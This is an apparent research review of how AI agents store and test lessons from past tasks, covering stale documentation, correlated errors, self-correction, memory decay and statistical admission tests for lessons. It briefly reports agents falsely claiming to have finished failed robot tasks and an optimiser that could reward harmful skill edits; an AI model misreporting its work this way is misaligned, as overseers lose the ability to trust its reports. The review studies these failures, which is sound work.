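Documentation misleads mainly by being out of date. In a case from *Codified Context* (2026), a specification still named data fields that the developers had replaced, and the coding agent sent its calculations through the old code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) recommends adding one sentence that tells agents to follow the existing code where it conflicts with the documentation and to report each conflict. With that sentence, the two agents tested reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs. Documentation can also be hard to apply automatically. *Why Static Skill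 Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) notes that many limits on how a service can be used appear only in ordinary prose, which leads to failures that agents often don't detect.

Documentation also has to come from somebody else. If the sales agent maintains the company's guide to the sales system, the guide may simply repeat the lesson about exports.

A person may know something that no record or manual contains, such as that the server was down on a particular Monday. But people make errors and disagree. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 fixes. Each fix received five judgments, and all five agreed for only 118 of the fixes. BIRD used double-blind annotation followed by expert review, but Jin and colleagues still found errors in over half of the questions they audited.

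Agents can also give a person's doubts too much weight. *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that challenging early models about their answers lowered their accuracy. A correction is more useful when it comes with a reason, because a reason like "the server was down" gives the agent information about exports that "are you sure?" doesn't.

### Other models and the agent itself

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. A developer who switches to a stronger reviewer may therefore get one that knows more but whose errors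 also overlap more with the first model's. When the models judged other models' answers, they overrated models weaker than themselves because they marked shared errors as correct. A different model is therefore more useful if it also gets different material, which for the export lesson could be the server log.

The agent's own reflection is the easiest check to run, but it is also the least independent. A model's review of its own answer without any new information is called intrinsic self-correction. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that it usually made answers worse. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. Some earlier work, including Shinn and colleagues' Reflexion, had reported gains, but Huang and colleagues pointed out that those systems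 used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so they never changed an answer that was already right.

Newer models are better at correcting their own work on some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on logic problems that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions. Review removed about 66% of the errors on average, and it changed at most 2.1% of answers from right to wrong. On difficult reasoning and expert-knowledge questions the gains were smaller, and one model changed 13.25% of answers from right to wrong. These results fit the idea of error independence. Checking a solution against written conditions is different from finding one, and easier, so the check needn't repeat the original error. But the sales agent has no such conditions for checking its lesson, and rereading the record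 can't reveal the server fault because the record doesn't contain it.

Sometimes the agent has the evidence it needs and doesn't use it. Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *RUIBench*, had two agents carry out tasks with a simulated robot. Claude Code, running on Opus 5.5, claimed to have finished in 82.1% of its failed attempts, and Codex, running on GPT-6 Astra, in 70.9%. On 23 of the tasks, the researchers showed a fresh judge the last camera images the agent had received. The judge identified 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same model without the history of the attempt. Showing the result to a fresh copy of the model may therefore be an easy improvement, though its value also depends on how often the copy rejects successful work.

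### When the evidence itself is wrong

The material an agent learns from contains errors even when no one has planted falsehoods in it. In *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how much such errors hurt learning. They ran three learning methods with two models, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on six benchmarks. They introduced one of four kinds of noise during learning, then froze the agent's skills and tested it on new tasks without noise. When the agent learned without noise, the average score rose from 66.3% to 71.1%.

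| Noise during learning | Gain, in percentage points | Share of the clean gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 100% |
| Irrelevant or misleading remarks in the instructions | 2.0 | 42.1% |
| Outcomes attached to the wrong attempt | 1.7 | 35.5% |
| Gaps in the records | 1.6 | 34.4% |
| Irrelevant and near-duplicate material among the evidence | 1.2 | 25.5% |

The percentages are large partly because the clean gain was small. Still, in five of the 24 combinations of method, model and noise, the agent scored lower than it had before any learning, though in two of those the drop was under 0.2 points. The stronger model lost less: with one method on spreadsheet tasks, the largest loss was 6.3 points for GPT-5.5 and 15.8 for DeepSeek. More practice on the same noisy tasks didn't help DeepSeek, whose gap to clean learning grew from 8.8 points in the first round to 16.3 in the third.

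The misattached outcomes show that agents can learn the wrong lesson even from a correct check. Every outcome came from the benchmark's own scorer, and every record accurately described an attempt, but the software had attached some outcomes to the wrong records. In the spreadsheet runs, where Yu and colleagues counted the mismatches, they affected 15% to 21% of cases. Averaged over all benchmarks, the agents still lost nearly two thirds of the improvement they would otherwise have made. A system that collects outside evidence therefore has to store which attempt each piece belongs to.

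## What to keep from a finished task

A developer can store the outcome of each task along with the full record, the lessons a model draws from that record, or both, with links between them.

The sales agent's lesson, "exports fail unless the date range is under 30 days", is shorter and easier to apply than the record it came from. But the number 30 appears nowhere in that record, which shows one failed export of 90 days and four successful exports of about 23 days each. The model supplied the number, and nobody can find that out later if the company keeps only the lesson. Records, however, are long and mostly irrelevant to the next task, and agents tend to copy the mistakes in them.

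### Lessons that get worse with each update

Many memory systems keep lessons and have a model update them as new records come in. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such lessons stay useful.

Their clearest experiment uses ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out from a few examples how to turn one coloured grid into another. GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of these puzzles without memory. The researchers gave it the same 19 again with their correct solutions, and had it update its lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about 53% of them. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share it failed, but the main text and the results chart show that this is roughly the share it solved.) When the model instead wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

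Some of that fall could come from the choice of puzzles. A model solves a hard puzzle on some tries and not on others, so it will tend to do worse when retested on puzzles chosen because it solved them. In a larger and fairer version of the test, with ten full runs on 33 puzzles, average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass of updates and 38.5% after ten. The choice of puzzles can't explain the drop between the first pass and the tenth, because both came after the puzzles were chosen.

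The pattern also appeared outside puzzles. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent completed 64% of its test tasks with lessons from eight examples, but 20% with lessons from 128, the same as without memory. Removing a single stored workflow from one WebShop memory raised the success rate. That workflow had led the agent to keep clicking through pages of results when it should have bought something.

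More capable models have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues gave four newer ones full control over their own memory, including the ability to delete entries, and followed them for 400 steps. All four improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and ended at 68%. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40% and then fell to 18%, while GLM 5.2 rose from 22% to 44% and fell back to 22%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and ended at 48%. A peak picked out afterwards is partly luck, so it is safer to compare the final score with the score without memory. By that measure, two models ended up worse, one was unchanged and one was better.

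### What goes wrong in the rewriting

The first of three causes that Zhang and colleagues identify is that models merge records that don't belong together. Their test bed, ARC-AGI Stream, gives the agent puzzles of six known types, so the researchers could count the mix-ups. When the model had to write lessons at every step, it often combined puzzles of different types. Their project page, *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, reproduces a lesson for puzzles in which a frame separates some objects from others. The lesson includes steps that belong to two other types, and the resulting procedure fits none of the three. The model was able to tell the types apart. When it could choose what to store, it built a clean set of examples covering all six, but this took 568 puzzles.

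Lessons also lose the conditions under which they apply. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, one lesson was to try a lighter, a fire or an oven in tasks about changing the state of a substance. That works for boiling water but is bad advice for freezing it. When the agent kept revising one store of lessons across 15 tasks, it collected over-general lessons about five times as fast as when it started a new store for each task, based on a model's labels for the entries.

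Finally, lessons can overfit, meaning they suit the examples the model has seen and little else. When the agent kept getting puzzles of one type, it still solved exact repeats but failed on small variations. In Zhang's example, a lesson about recolouring the largest object at first specified that the property to compare was size. Fifty rounds later, the lesson referred only to a "derived per-object numeric attribute", so a reader could no longer tell what to measure. That looks more like a lost detail than overfitting, so the causes probably overlap.

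Another experiment separated the steps of an update by changing only what GPT-5.4 could see and do when it updated its lessons. The model went through the same puzzles in the same order each time.

| How the model could update its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
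| Add lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

In these figures, forbidding rewriting gained only 6.8 points when the model could still see its old lessons, and hiding those lessons gained another 20, although Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step. A model that reads its old lessons while writing new ones can carry an early mistake forward, but if it reads only the new record, its next mistake is at least separate from the earlier ones.

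Evidence from another system also counts against rewriting lessons. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of updating lessons on WebArena, a set of working websites that includes an online shop and the code-hosting site GitLab. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 64.2% of the tasks without memory, 70.1% when the system could only add lessons, and 72.9% when it could also delete lessons and replace them with new ones. When the system could edit and merge lessons freely, the figure fell to 54.6%. A developer who wants to change a lesson should therefore have the system retire it and write a new one, and should keep the records the system needs to do so.

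### Guidance for one task only

Wang and colleagues go further and store no lessons. Their design, Anti-Persistence, keeps the record of every task, along with its outcome. When a new task arrives, the software finds up to five records of similar tasks. It either shows them to the agent unedited or has a model write guidance from them. The guidance can describe actions that worked, an overall plan, or mistakes to avoid. After the task, the software stores the new record and discards any guidance.

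The software chooses among these four options by looking up how each one did on up to ten similar tasks. An attempt earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus 0.05 if a model had to write guidance. For each option, the software averages these rewards, with more weight on similar and recent tasks, and then picks the option with the highest value of

average reward + 0.5 × √(ln N / n),

where N is the number of past tasks it looked up and n is the number that used the option. The second term is a bonus for options with few trials. If N is 10, an option with two trials gets a bonus of 0.54 and one with four trials gets 0.38. An option that did badly early on therefore gets another chance, which is some protection against the hot stove effect.

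Wang and colleagues tested Anti-Persistence with three models on three benchmarks, after ten rounds of 50 practice tasks each. It completed 59.9% of new tasks on average, compared with 53.5% for agents that kept only records, 49.0% for those that kept only lessons, and 49.3% for those that kept both. Agents without memory averaged about 41%, so lessons helped on their own, but adding them to records made the agents worse. Anti-Persistence writes guidance for each task, yet it used about as many model calls per task as the records-only agents, averaging about 9.3 compared with 9.5.

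These designs differ in several ways, so the researchers also ran a narrower comparison in which the software wrote guidance as before but stored it for later tasks. Discarding the guidance instead raised success in all four settings. Llama-4-Scout's success rate rose from 26.7% to 54.7% on the household tasks of ALFWorld and from 34.0% to 46.3% on WebShop. Qwen3-Coder-Next, the stronger model on both benchmarks, gained 3.3 and 6.7 points.

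This is good evidence that guidance written for one task can hurt performance on another, at least with these models. It is weaker evidence that the guidance was false, because old guidance also lengthens the agent's input, and the models may have had too much to read. Retrieving more records didn't always help either. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 96.0% of ALFWorld tasks when the software retrieved five records per task and 91.3% when it retrieved ten.

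When GPT-5.5 checked each new lesson before it entered a lessons-only memory, success on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the filtered lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

Throwing guidance away has drawbacks too. The agent loses reliable knowledge, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and the company has no stored lesson to read and correct. An old error can still come back through the records, and the company would have no stored guidance showing that it had returned.

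### The case for lessons

Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, find that abstract lessons transfer better than detailed records. This is plausible because a detailed record describes particular objects and commands that a different task may not have. The test puzzles in ARC-AGI Stream come from the same six types as the practice puzzles, which favours an agent that can look up a close match.

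Zhang and colleagues' own results don't all favor records over lessons. They compared four ways of writing lessons with six ways of using records, in seven combinations of model and benchmark. Records gave the best score in five combinations and lessons in two, both on AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday applications. Records also had more chances to get the best score, because more ways of using them were tested in each combination.

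In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that lessons from practice runs carried over to new items in a game much better than to new software. They had a model write up to three lessons from each run and gave all the lessons to an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In PlanCraft, where the agent crafts items in Minecraft, the lessons raised success from 72.3% to 88.7% on items it had practised and from 56.3% to 73.0%, just as large a gain, on items it had never made. In AppWorld, success rose from 75.4% to 86.8% on tasks with familiar apps, but only from 72.7% to 73.7% on tasks that needed unfamiliar ones. Lee and colleagues didn't test an agent with records alone, so it's unclear whether records would have done worse.

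A lesson's usefulness also depends on how the model writes it. Hippo has the agent attempt each task eight times and compares the attempts, so that the lesson can focus on the decision that separated success from failure. On WebArena, the agent succeeded on 70.1% of tasks with lessons from these comparisons when the system only added to its store. With lessons that summarised each attempt separately, it succeeded on 61.3%, which is below the 64.2% without memory. In a longer test by Song and colleagues, Hippo held 83 lessons after 400 software tasks and solved 82% of a fixed set of 50 unfamiliar tasks, while a version that never deleted anything solved 66%. However, attempting every task eight times takes a lot of extra work, and an agent that sends invoices or changes customer accounts can't repeat its work eight times.

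Even a good lesson may have no effect. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) describes experiments across four memory systems, 13 models and nine environments that altered or damaged agents' stored experience to see whether their behaviour changed. Damage to full records consistently changed what the agents did, but the agents often ignored or misread condensed lessons, even when they had no other experience to draw on. The paper gives three reasons: the lessons can be too vague, models pay more attention to the current task than to stored experience, and on some tasks the model already knows enough. Song and colleagues cite the same work's finding that replacing lessons with meaningless symbols didn't consistently reduce success.

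A lesson that doesn't help may therefore be correct but ignored by the agent. This also makes the comparisons above harder to interpret, because a low score for lessons could mean either that they misled the agent or that it ignored them.

For tasks that change little each time, such as a weekly report, the experiments support giving the agent a few relevant records. Lessons seem more useful when tasks vary or the records are too long to show the agent. In either case the developer should keep the records, because a model can use them to write new lessons but can't reconstruct them from the lessons.

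### Linking each lesson to its record

Lee and colleagues' system, WikiTrace, keeps both lessons and raw records, and links them. Each lesson is a short document that states the advice, when it applies, and which run it came from. It links to a summary of why that run succeeded or failed, and to the raw record of every action and result. The system never edits or merges lessons, so each has exactly one source.

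At the start of a task, the agent sees all the lessons and a list of the three most similar past runs. Its instructions are to open the source of a lesson if the lesson lacks a detail it needs, came from a failed run, or conflicts with another lesson. It should also look at the sources whenever an action fails.

An example from ALFWorld shows how the record of a run can reveal an error in a rule drawn from it. In some ALFWorld tasks, the agent must look at an object under a lamp. According to a rule in one memory, such a task was complete once the lamp was on and the object was beside it. But in one of the runs behind the rule, the lamp was on and a pencil lay next to it, and the task continued until the agent picked up the pencil. An agent that had the rule but not the record switched on a lamp beside a vase, declared the task finished, and failed a task it could do without memory.

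WikiTrace scored 90.2 on average across eight sets of tasks, compared with 87.0 for the same lessons without links and 79.5 for the agent without memory. Links also reduced regression, the share of tasks the agent solves without memory but fails with it, from 6.5% to 4.5%. Both rates are low, given that agents don't perform the same way every time. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had mostly solved before.

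The links may not account for all of the 3.2-point improvement. WikiTrace also did better, by 0.6 to 12.4 points, in runs where the agent never opened a source. In those runs the agent still saw which run each lesson came from and whether that run had succeeded, and its instructions warned it to check. The labels and the warning may have been enough to make it more selective, since it reported using fewer lessons. Opening the sources also seems to help. WikiTrace's lead over unlinked lessons was 10.4 points when the agent opened a source because something had gone wrong, and 3.7 points when nothing had. But the agent chose when to look, so these runs differ in other ways too. WikiTrace cost 1.17 times as much per task as the lessons alone.

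Lee and colleagues also examined 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task it had solved in all three attempts without memory. The cases come from five memory methods, including WikiTrace. A model compared each failed run with a successful one, found where they diverged, and chose a cause for the failure.

| Cause of the failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agent followed a memory item that was wrong | 70 |
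| The item was right but didn't apply to the task | 41 |
| The agent misread or misused a suitable item | 45 |
| The agent followed a sound item when memory held a better one | 28 |
| No link to memory | 171 |

Nearly half of the failures had no visible connection to memory, and only a fifth came from a false item, so a company that blames every new failure on its agent's notes would often delete the wrong thing. Links should help most when an item is wrong or doesn't apply. Those two causes account for 13 failures with WikiTrace and 26 with the same lessons without links. The categories depend on a model's reading of the agent's stated reasoning, which may not be what drove its choices.

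Failed runs are worth keeping too. On PlanCraft and ScienceWorld, lessons from failed runs helped more than lessons from successful ones, and the two together helped most. But lessons from failures are riskier, because a model has to guess which of many actions caused the failure. With failed runs alone and no links, regression reached 9.3% on PlanCraft and 9.4% on ScienceWorld. Links lowered these figures to 7.1% and 8.9%.

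### When a correct answer hides a bad procedure

Successful runs can also mislead. Song and colleagues describe an early version of Hippo that was asked to find GitLab repositories that the user had contributed to and that had more than 100 stars, the site's version of likes. The model that wrote the lessons could see that the correct answer was "N/A", and it wrote a lesson to answer "N/A" if no repository had more than 100 stars.

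That advice is correct, but it doesn't explain how to search. On three related tasks, the agent retrieved the lesson and answered "N/A", although each task had repositories to name. It failed all eight attempts at each task.

A later version left lucky successes out of the comparison and no longer showed the correct answer to the model writing the lesson. This time the lesson was to open the user's own projects, sort them by stars and check the counts. The agent then succeeded in all eight attempts at each of the same three tasks. Song and colleagues note that they made both changes at once, so we can't tell from this case which one mattered.

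Lucky successes are common enough to matter. In another run, the agent looked at a list of projects, noted that it still had to check the user's contributions, and stopped without answering. The benchmark's automatic grader marked the empty answer correct because the expected answer was "N/A". Hippo's judge, a model that reads the whole run, flagged 412 of 7,937 accepted runs as lucky, and in 345 of those the agent gave no answer. Two people checked a sample and agreed that 86 of the 94 flagged runs on which they reached a clear verdict were lucky.

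A correct result doesn't show that every step behind it was necessary, so the steps need their own evidence. The sales report could come out right every Monday even if the agent never needed to split the export. A record should therefore include what the agent checked along the way, so that a reader can tell whether a correct result was verified or lucky.

### Writing a lesson that can be found wrong

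The sales agent's lesson is hard to correct because it doesn't include any way to discover that it is false. A better lesson includes a claim, its conditions, its source record, what would refute it, its date, and the next check. WikiTrace's lessons already include a claim, conditions and a source. The other three parts are supported by reasoning, not by an experiment.

The claim in a saved lesson should separate what happened from the model's explanation of it. The conditions should cover where the agent has and hasn't tried the advice, since this information tends to get lost when lessons are rewritten. The source should include the task's outcome and any lessons the agent could see at the time, so that a reader can tell whether support for a lesson is independent or resulted from the agent using that lesson.

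It is best to write down what would refute a lesson before any such evidence arrives. Otherwise an agent that trusts the lesson can explain away each exception. Noting which results wouldn't count as support also helps. Recording the date shows how long the lesson has had to go out of date. Scheduling the next check is particularly important for advice to avoid something, because an agent that follows the advice will never test it in ordinary work.

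If the export failed on Monday 2 November 2026, the sales agent could have written:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | One 90-day export timed out, and four exports of about 23 days worked. The system may limit the date range. |
| Conditions | Order exports for the Monday report. Ranges between 23 and 90 days are untested. |
| Source record | Sales report of 2 November 2026, completed. No earlier lesson about exports in view. |
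| What would refute it | A server log that shows a fault at the time of the timeout, or 90-day exports that work on several ordinary Mondays. Short exports that work are not support. |
| Date | Learned on 2 November 2026. Not checked since. |
| Next check | 9 November 2026: try the 90-day export first, and split it only if it fails. |

This version is several times longer than the original, and agents already overlook short lessons. The software could show the agent only the claim, the conditions and any check that is due, with a link to the rest.

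On 9 November, the agent would try the long export. If the cause was a server fault, the export would work, and the lesson would be in doubt after one week instead of going unquestioned for months. If there is a limit, the only loss from checking would be one failed export.

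## Testing a lesson before it may guide work

A carefully written lesson can still be false. An admission test is a check that a lesson must pass before it may influence the agent's work. The test that needs the least compute compares the lesson with the record it came from, which takes a single call to a model. Review by several models needs a little more. Replaying a past task takes at least one full run of the agent, and a trial on new tasks can take hundreds of runs.

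### Checking the lesson against its record

The sales agent's original lesson would fail a comparison with its record, because nothing in the record supports a 30-day limit. The reworded claim, that the system may limit the date range, would pass, because the record doesn't show the server fault.

*Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) tested how well models make such comparisons, using 400 memories that two systems had written from long conversations. According to one memory, a woman was building a sports academy, when she had only said that she hoped to. These memories were about people rather than tasks, but lessons about tasks can overstate their sources in the same way.

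Each memory cited passages to support it. Those passages did not sufficiently support 42.5% of the memories in one collection and 51.0% in the other. In about 60% of these cases, the missing support was elsewhere in the earlier conversation, so a checker should search the whole record before it rejects a lesson. After a wider search, 17% to 21% of all the memories still lacked support.

The models approved most of the unsupported memories, from 59% to 90% depending on the model and method. They approved 84% to 97% of the supported ones. The most selective combination approved 93.9% of supported memories and 59.0% of unsupported ones, so its approval multiplies the odds that a memory is supported by about 1.6. If a memory had an 80% chance of being supported before the check, approval would raise that to only about 86%.

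Longer checklists can make models reject more memories that the evidence supports. Liu and Zhao asked the models to confirm four further true details, without changing the memory or the evidence. Gemma-4-31B's approval of supported memories fell from 93.3% to 2.6%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 97.4% to 35.5%, while Qwen3-30B-A3B's barely changed. A developer should test any checklist on lessons already known to be right before relying on it.

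### Review by several models

*Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a review process called Execute-Distill-Verify. It is meant to prevent the "Self-Confirmation Trap", in which an agent makes an error and then stores a lesson that endorses the error. Suppose an airline's rules forbid paying for a changed booking with a travel certificate. An agent tries to pay with one, the payment fails, and the agent concludes that it should reorder the steps and try the certificate again.

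In the Execute step, two different models each carry out the task twice, without seeing each other's work. In the Distill step, a third model reads the records of all four runs, along with the rules and the tools' replies. It picks the best run, putting compliance with the rules first, then accuracy, then efficiency. It compares that run with the others and proposes one to three lessons, stating when each applies. In the Verify step, the two models that did the task judge each lesson separately, with instructions to reject by default. The system stores a lesson only if both approve it.

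Three people, who didn't know which method had produced each lesson, then examined stored lessons from online-shop tasks on which at least one run had failed. Traps made up 22% of the lessons that agents had drawn from their own single runs, 11% of those that one model had drawn by comparing four of its own runs, and 5% of those from Execute-Distill-Verify. Comparing several runs seems to account for much of the improvement, and review for only some of it. The paper doesn't report how many lessons the people examined, so the uncertainty in these rates is unknown.

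A separate experiment isolated the review by applying different rules to one pool of proposed lessons, 80% of which were right according to human judges. For 100 lessons, the results work out as follows:

| Rule for keeping a lesson | Right lessons kept | Wrong lessons kept | Share of kept lessons that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 80 | 20 | 80.0% |
| Keep 68 at random | 54.4 | 13.6 | 80.0% |
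| Reviewer A approves | 72 | 8 | 90.0% |
| Reviewer B approves | 70.4 | 6.4 | 91.7% |
| Both approve | 65.6 | 2.4 | 96.5% |

Requiring both approvals removes 17.6 of the 20 wrong lessons but also loses 14.4 of the 80 right ones. That is 5.6 more wrong lessons removed and 6.4 more right ones lost than with reviewer A alone. Adding reviewer B is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong lesson does somewhat more harm than a right one does good.

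Reviewer A passed 40% of the wrong lessons and reviewer B passed 32%. If their errors were independent, 12.8% of the wrong lessons (0.40 × 0.32) would pass both reviewers. The actual figure was 12%, which is encouraging because different models often share errors. But these percentages would fit a pool of as few as 25 wrong lessons, of which three passed both reviewers. In a pool that small, a fourth would have raised the figure to 16%.

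Once the four runs exist, review adds only about 6% to the tokens that the system uses to build its memory. Its effect on later work is also modest. On the shop tasks that the lessons came from, the agent succeeded 82.2% of the time without memory, 87.1% with unreviewed lessons and 88.6% with reviewed ones. The whole process, Execute-Distill-Verify, also helped on new tasks. Across three kinds of customer service, success averaged 76.4% without memory, 76.5% with lessons from direct reflection and 85.1% with Execute-Distill-Verify.

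The reviewers' instructions put the company's rules and previously stored lessons in the same field, so a reviewer could mistake a false lesson for a rule and approve new lessons that agree with it. A developer should keep the rules separate from the stored lessons.

### What a wrong lesson does to later work

To measure the damage, Zhu and colleagues picked new shop tasks for which the software had retrieved a confirmed trap. They ran the agent with the lesson as it stood, with the lesson removed, and with its false claim corrected, 60 runs each:

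| Erroneous lesson | Runs that repeated the error | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Left in place | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

The agent made the error in 30% of runs even without the lesson, so the lesson seems to have raised the error rate by about 20 percentage points. This existing tendency may also be why correction worked better than removal, since a warning helps an agent that is already prone to the mistake.

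The success rates are less certain than they look. If all 60 runs had been separate tasks, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 40% and 55% about one time in ten. The gap between 40% and 65% would be much less likely to arise by chance. But the 60 runs may include repeats of the same tasks, which would weaken both comparisons.

### Replaying a past task

Replaying a task with a lesson in memory tests whether the lesson helps, which a reviewer can only predict. *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026) describes a system that reruns the source task with the revised memory. If the original run failed, the system keeps the revision only if the new run succeeds or improves by a set amount. If the new run does neither, the system tries more revisions, up to a limit, and restores the old memory if none of them passes.

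This test would wrongly pass the sales agent's lesson, because short exports work with or without a limit. The developer also needs to run the task without the lesson. If both runs succeed, that would show that the lesson made no difference to the outcome.

Liu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *SEDM*, compare an agent's results with and without a memory. Their original version replayed the task the memory came from, which they acknowledge can overestimate the memory's value because the agent has already seen that task. A stricter version finds three similar tasks and runs each one three times with the memory and three times without, 18 runs in total. It also rejects any memory that contains the answer to a test task. A memory passes if it doesn't lower the average result, so the test screens for harmful memories but lets useless ones through.

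Liu and colleagues store summaries of the tools' replies so they can replay a task without the original environment, which helps when the task isn't safe to repeat. *TeleTune* (2026) also works offline. It keeps a change to its skills only if the change raises a score on separate logs of past work. But a log contains replies only to the actions the agent took, so the log of Monday's failed run can't show how the sales system would have handled a 90-day export an hour later.

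### Trials on new tasks

The strongest test for admitting a lesson compares the agent's work with and without it on tasks that were not used to produce the lesson. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to updates of a single skill document. It divides the tasks into a training set for producing edits, a selection set for accepting or rejecting them, and a test set for the final measurement.

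The agent runs a batch of training tasks, typically 40. A separate model reads the successes and failures in small groups and proposes adding, deleting or replacing parts of the skill. The system applies the best edits, up to four, and the agent then attempts the selection tasks with the edited skill. The system accepts the edits only if the score is strictly higher than before. It records rejected edits to make the model less likely to propose them again.

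In the GPT-5.5 runs on six benchmarks, only one to four updates per benchmark passed this procedure. The average test score rose from 58.8% without a skill to 82.3%. On OfficeQA, a set of questions about office documents, a single accepted update raised the score from 33.1% to 72.1%. The procedure accepts or rejects each update as a whole, so it can accept a bad rule along with good ones.

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, got much weaker results on longer tasks, such as repairing a computer system or running a business workflow. They tested SkillOpt and two similar methods, GEPA and SkillAdam, with selection sets of at most 30 tasks. The 16 learned skills raised test success by an average of only 0.1 points over the starting skill, and the agent read about 16% more input. Yet on the selection tasks, SkillOpt and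 GEPA had shown gains of 3 to 17 points with one of the two models.

To see how much of this could be luck, Zhou and colleagues simulated the same selection procedure with candidates identical to the starting skill. A gate that accepts any higher score accepted an unchanged skill 24% to 41% of the time. For SkillOpt and GEPA with that model, the full procedure had a 56% to 94% chance of producing gains at least as large as the reported ones, partly because each run's progress was measured from an unusually low starting score.

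The starting point probably explains much of the disagreement between the two papers. Zhou and colleagues began with a good hand-written skill, while Yang and colleagues' headline figures compare the learned skill with no skill. When Zhou's team started SkillOpt from the words "Solve the task.", test success on business workflows rose from 25.0% to 43.3%, compared with 37.2% for the hand-written skill. On customer service, where those three words already worked nearly as well as the hand-written skill, SkillOpt brought no improvement. Zhou's team also gave SkillOpt fewer passes over the training tasks in most runs. A held-out trial can detect large improvements, but once those have been made, differences in scores on a small selection set are mostly due to chance.

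Even a large trial tests only what its score measures. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) scored malicious tasks by whether the agent achieved the harmful objective, so SkillOpt's gate could accept an edit because it made the agent better at causing harm. A trial also can't test a rule that none of its tasks require. *SkillZip* (Bai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that deleting a rare exception can do more damage than deleting several paragraphs of explanation. Kargwal's *Self-improving agents* recommends rerunning a saved set of past successes and known safety cases for each change.

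### How many tasks a trial needs

Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks, and a lesson would raise that to 70%. A developer gives one group of tasks to the agent with the lesson and another group to the agent without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise with the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 350 tasks.

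The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Halving the expected improvement roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed, so testing a typical lesson, which affects only a few tasks, would require thousands.

Running the same tasks both ways is more efficient, because differences in difficulty cancel out. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues with 489 questions, retrieved memories turned 73 failures into successes and 32 successes into failures, and the other 384 results stayed the same. Suppose a lesson fixes 16% of tasks and breaks 6%, which is a similar pattern and gives the same rise of 10 points. If s is the share of tasks that change and d is the net rise, the developer needs

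n = (1.96√s + 0.84√(s − d²))² / d² ≈ 170 tasks,

with s = 0.22 and d = 0.10. Each task runs once with the lesson and once without, which makes 340 runs instead of 700.

Testing many lessons raises the chance that at least one useless lesson passes by luck. If each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 useless lessons passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. (For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the figure would be 40%, because half of the false alarms point to harm.) To bring the overall risk back to about 5%, the developer could cut each useless lesson's chance of passing to 0.05 / 20, or 0.25%, but this takes about 600 tasks per group instead of 350. Retesting only the few lessons that passed, using fresh tasks, requires fewer tasks overall. A useless lesson's chance of passing two independent tests is 0.05², which is also 0.25%.

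### Why a test set wears out

A developer who keeps choosing edits by their score on the same 30 tasks will gradually choose edits that suit those tasks. Some edits will have scored well by luck, and they stay in the skill and raise the score the developer sees. In two of Zhou and colleagues' runs, the score on the selection tasks climbed another 6.7 points after the first accepted edit, while the advantage on new tasks stayed within 2.7 points of its earlier level.

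Information about the selection tasks can also leak into the edits. SkillOpt gives the model that writes its edits the amount by which each rejected edit lowered the selection score, which influences the edits it writes next. To avoid misleading final results, SkillOpt keeps the test set out of this process. But a company that changes a skill after seeing its test result, then tests again on the same test set, is using it as a second selection set.

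The best remedy is a supply of fresh tasks. *Prompt2Skill* (2026) compares the candidate and the current skill on the same new batch in each round, and uses a frozen selection set only at the end. When new tasks are scarce, the developer can require the candidate to win again before accepting it. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, this rule cut the share of unchanged skills that were accepted to between 6% and 17%, and kept 55% to 94% of the edits that truly solved two more tasks. Repeating the same tasks reduces the effect of lucky runs, but it can't correct for a set of tasks that happens to favour the edit.

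### With only ten tasks

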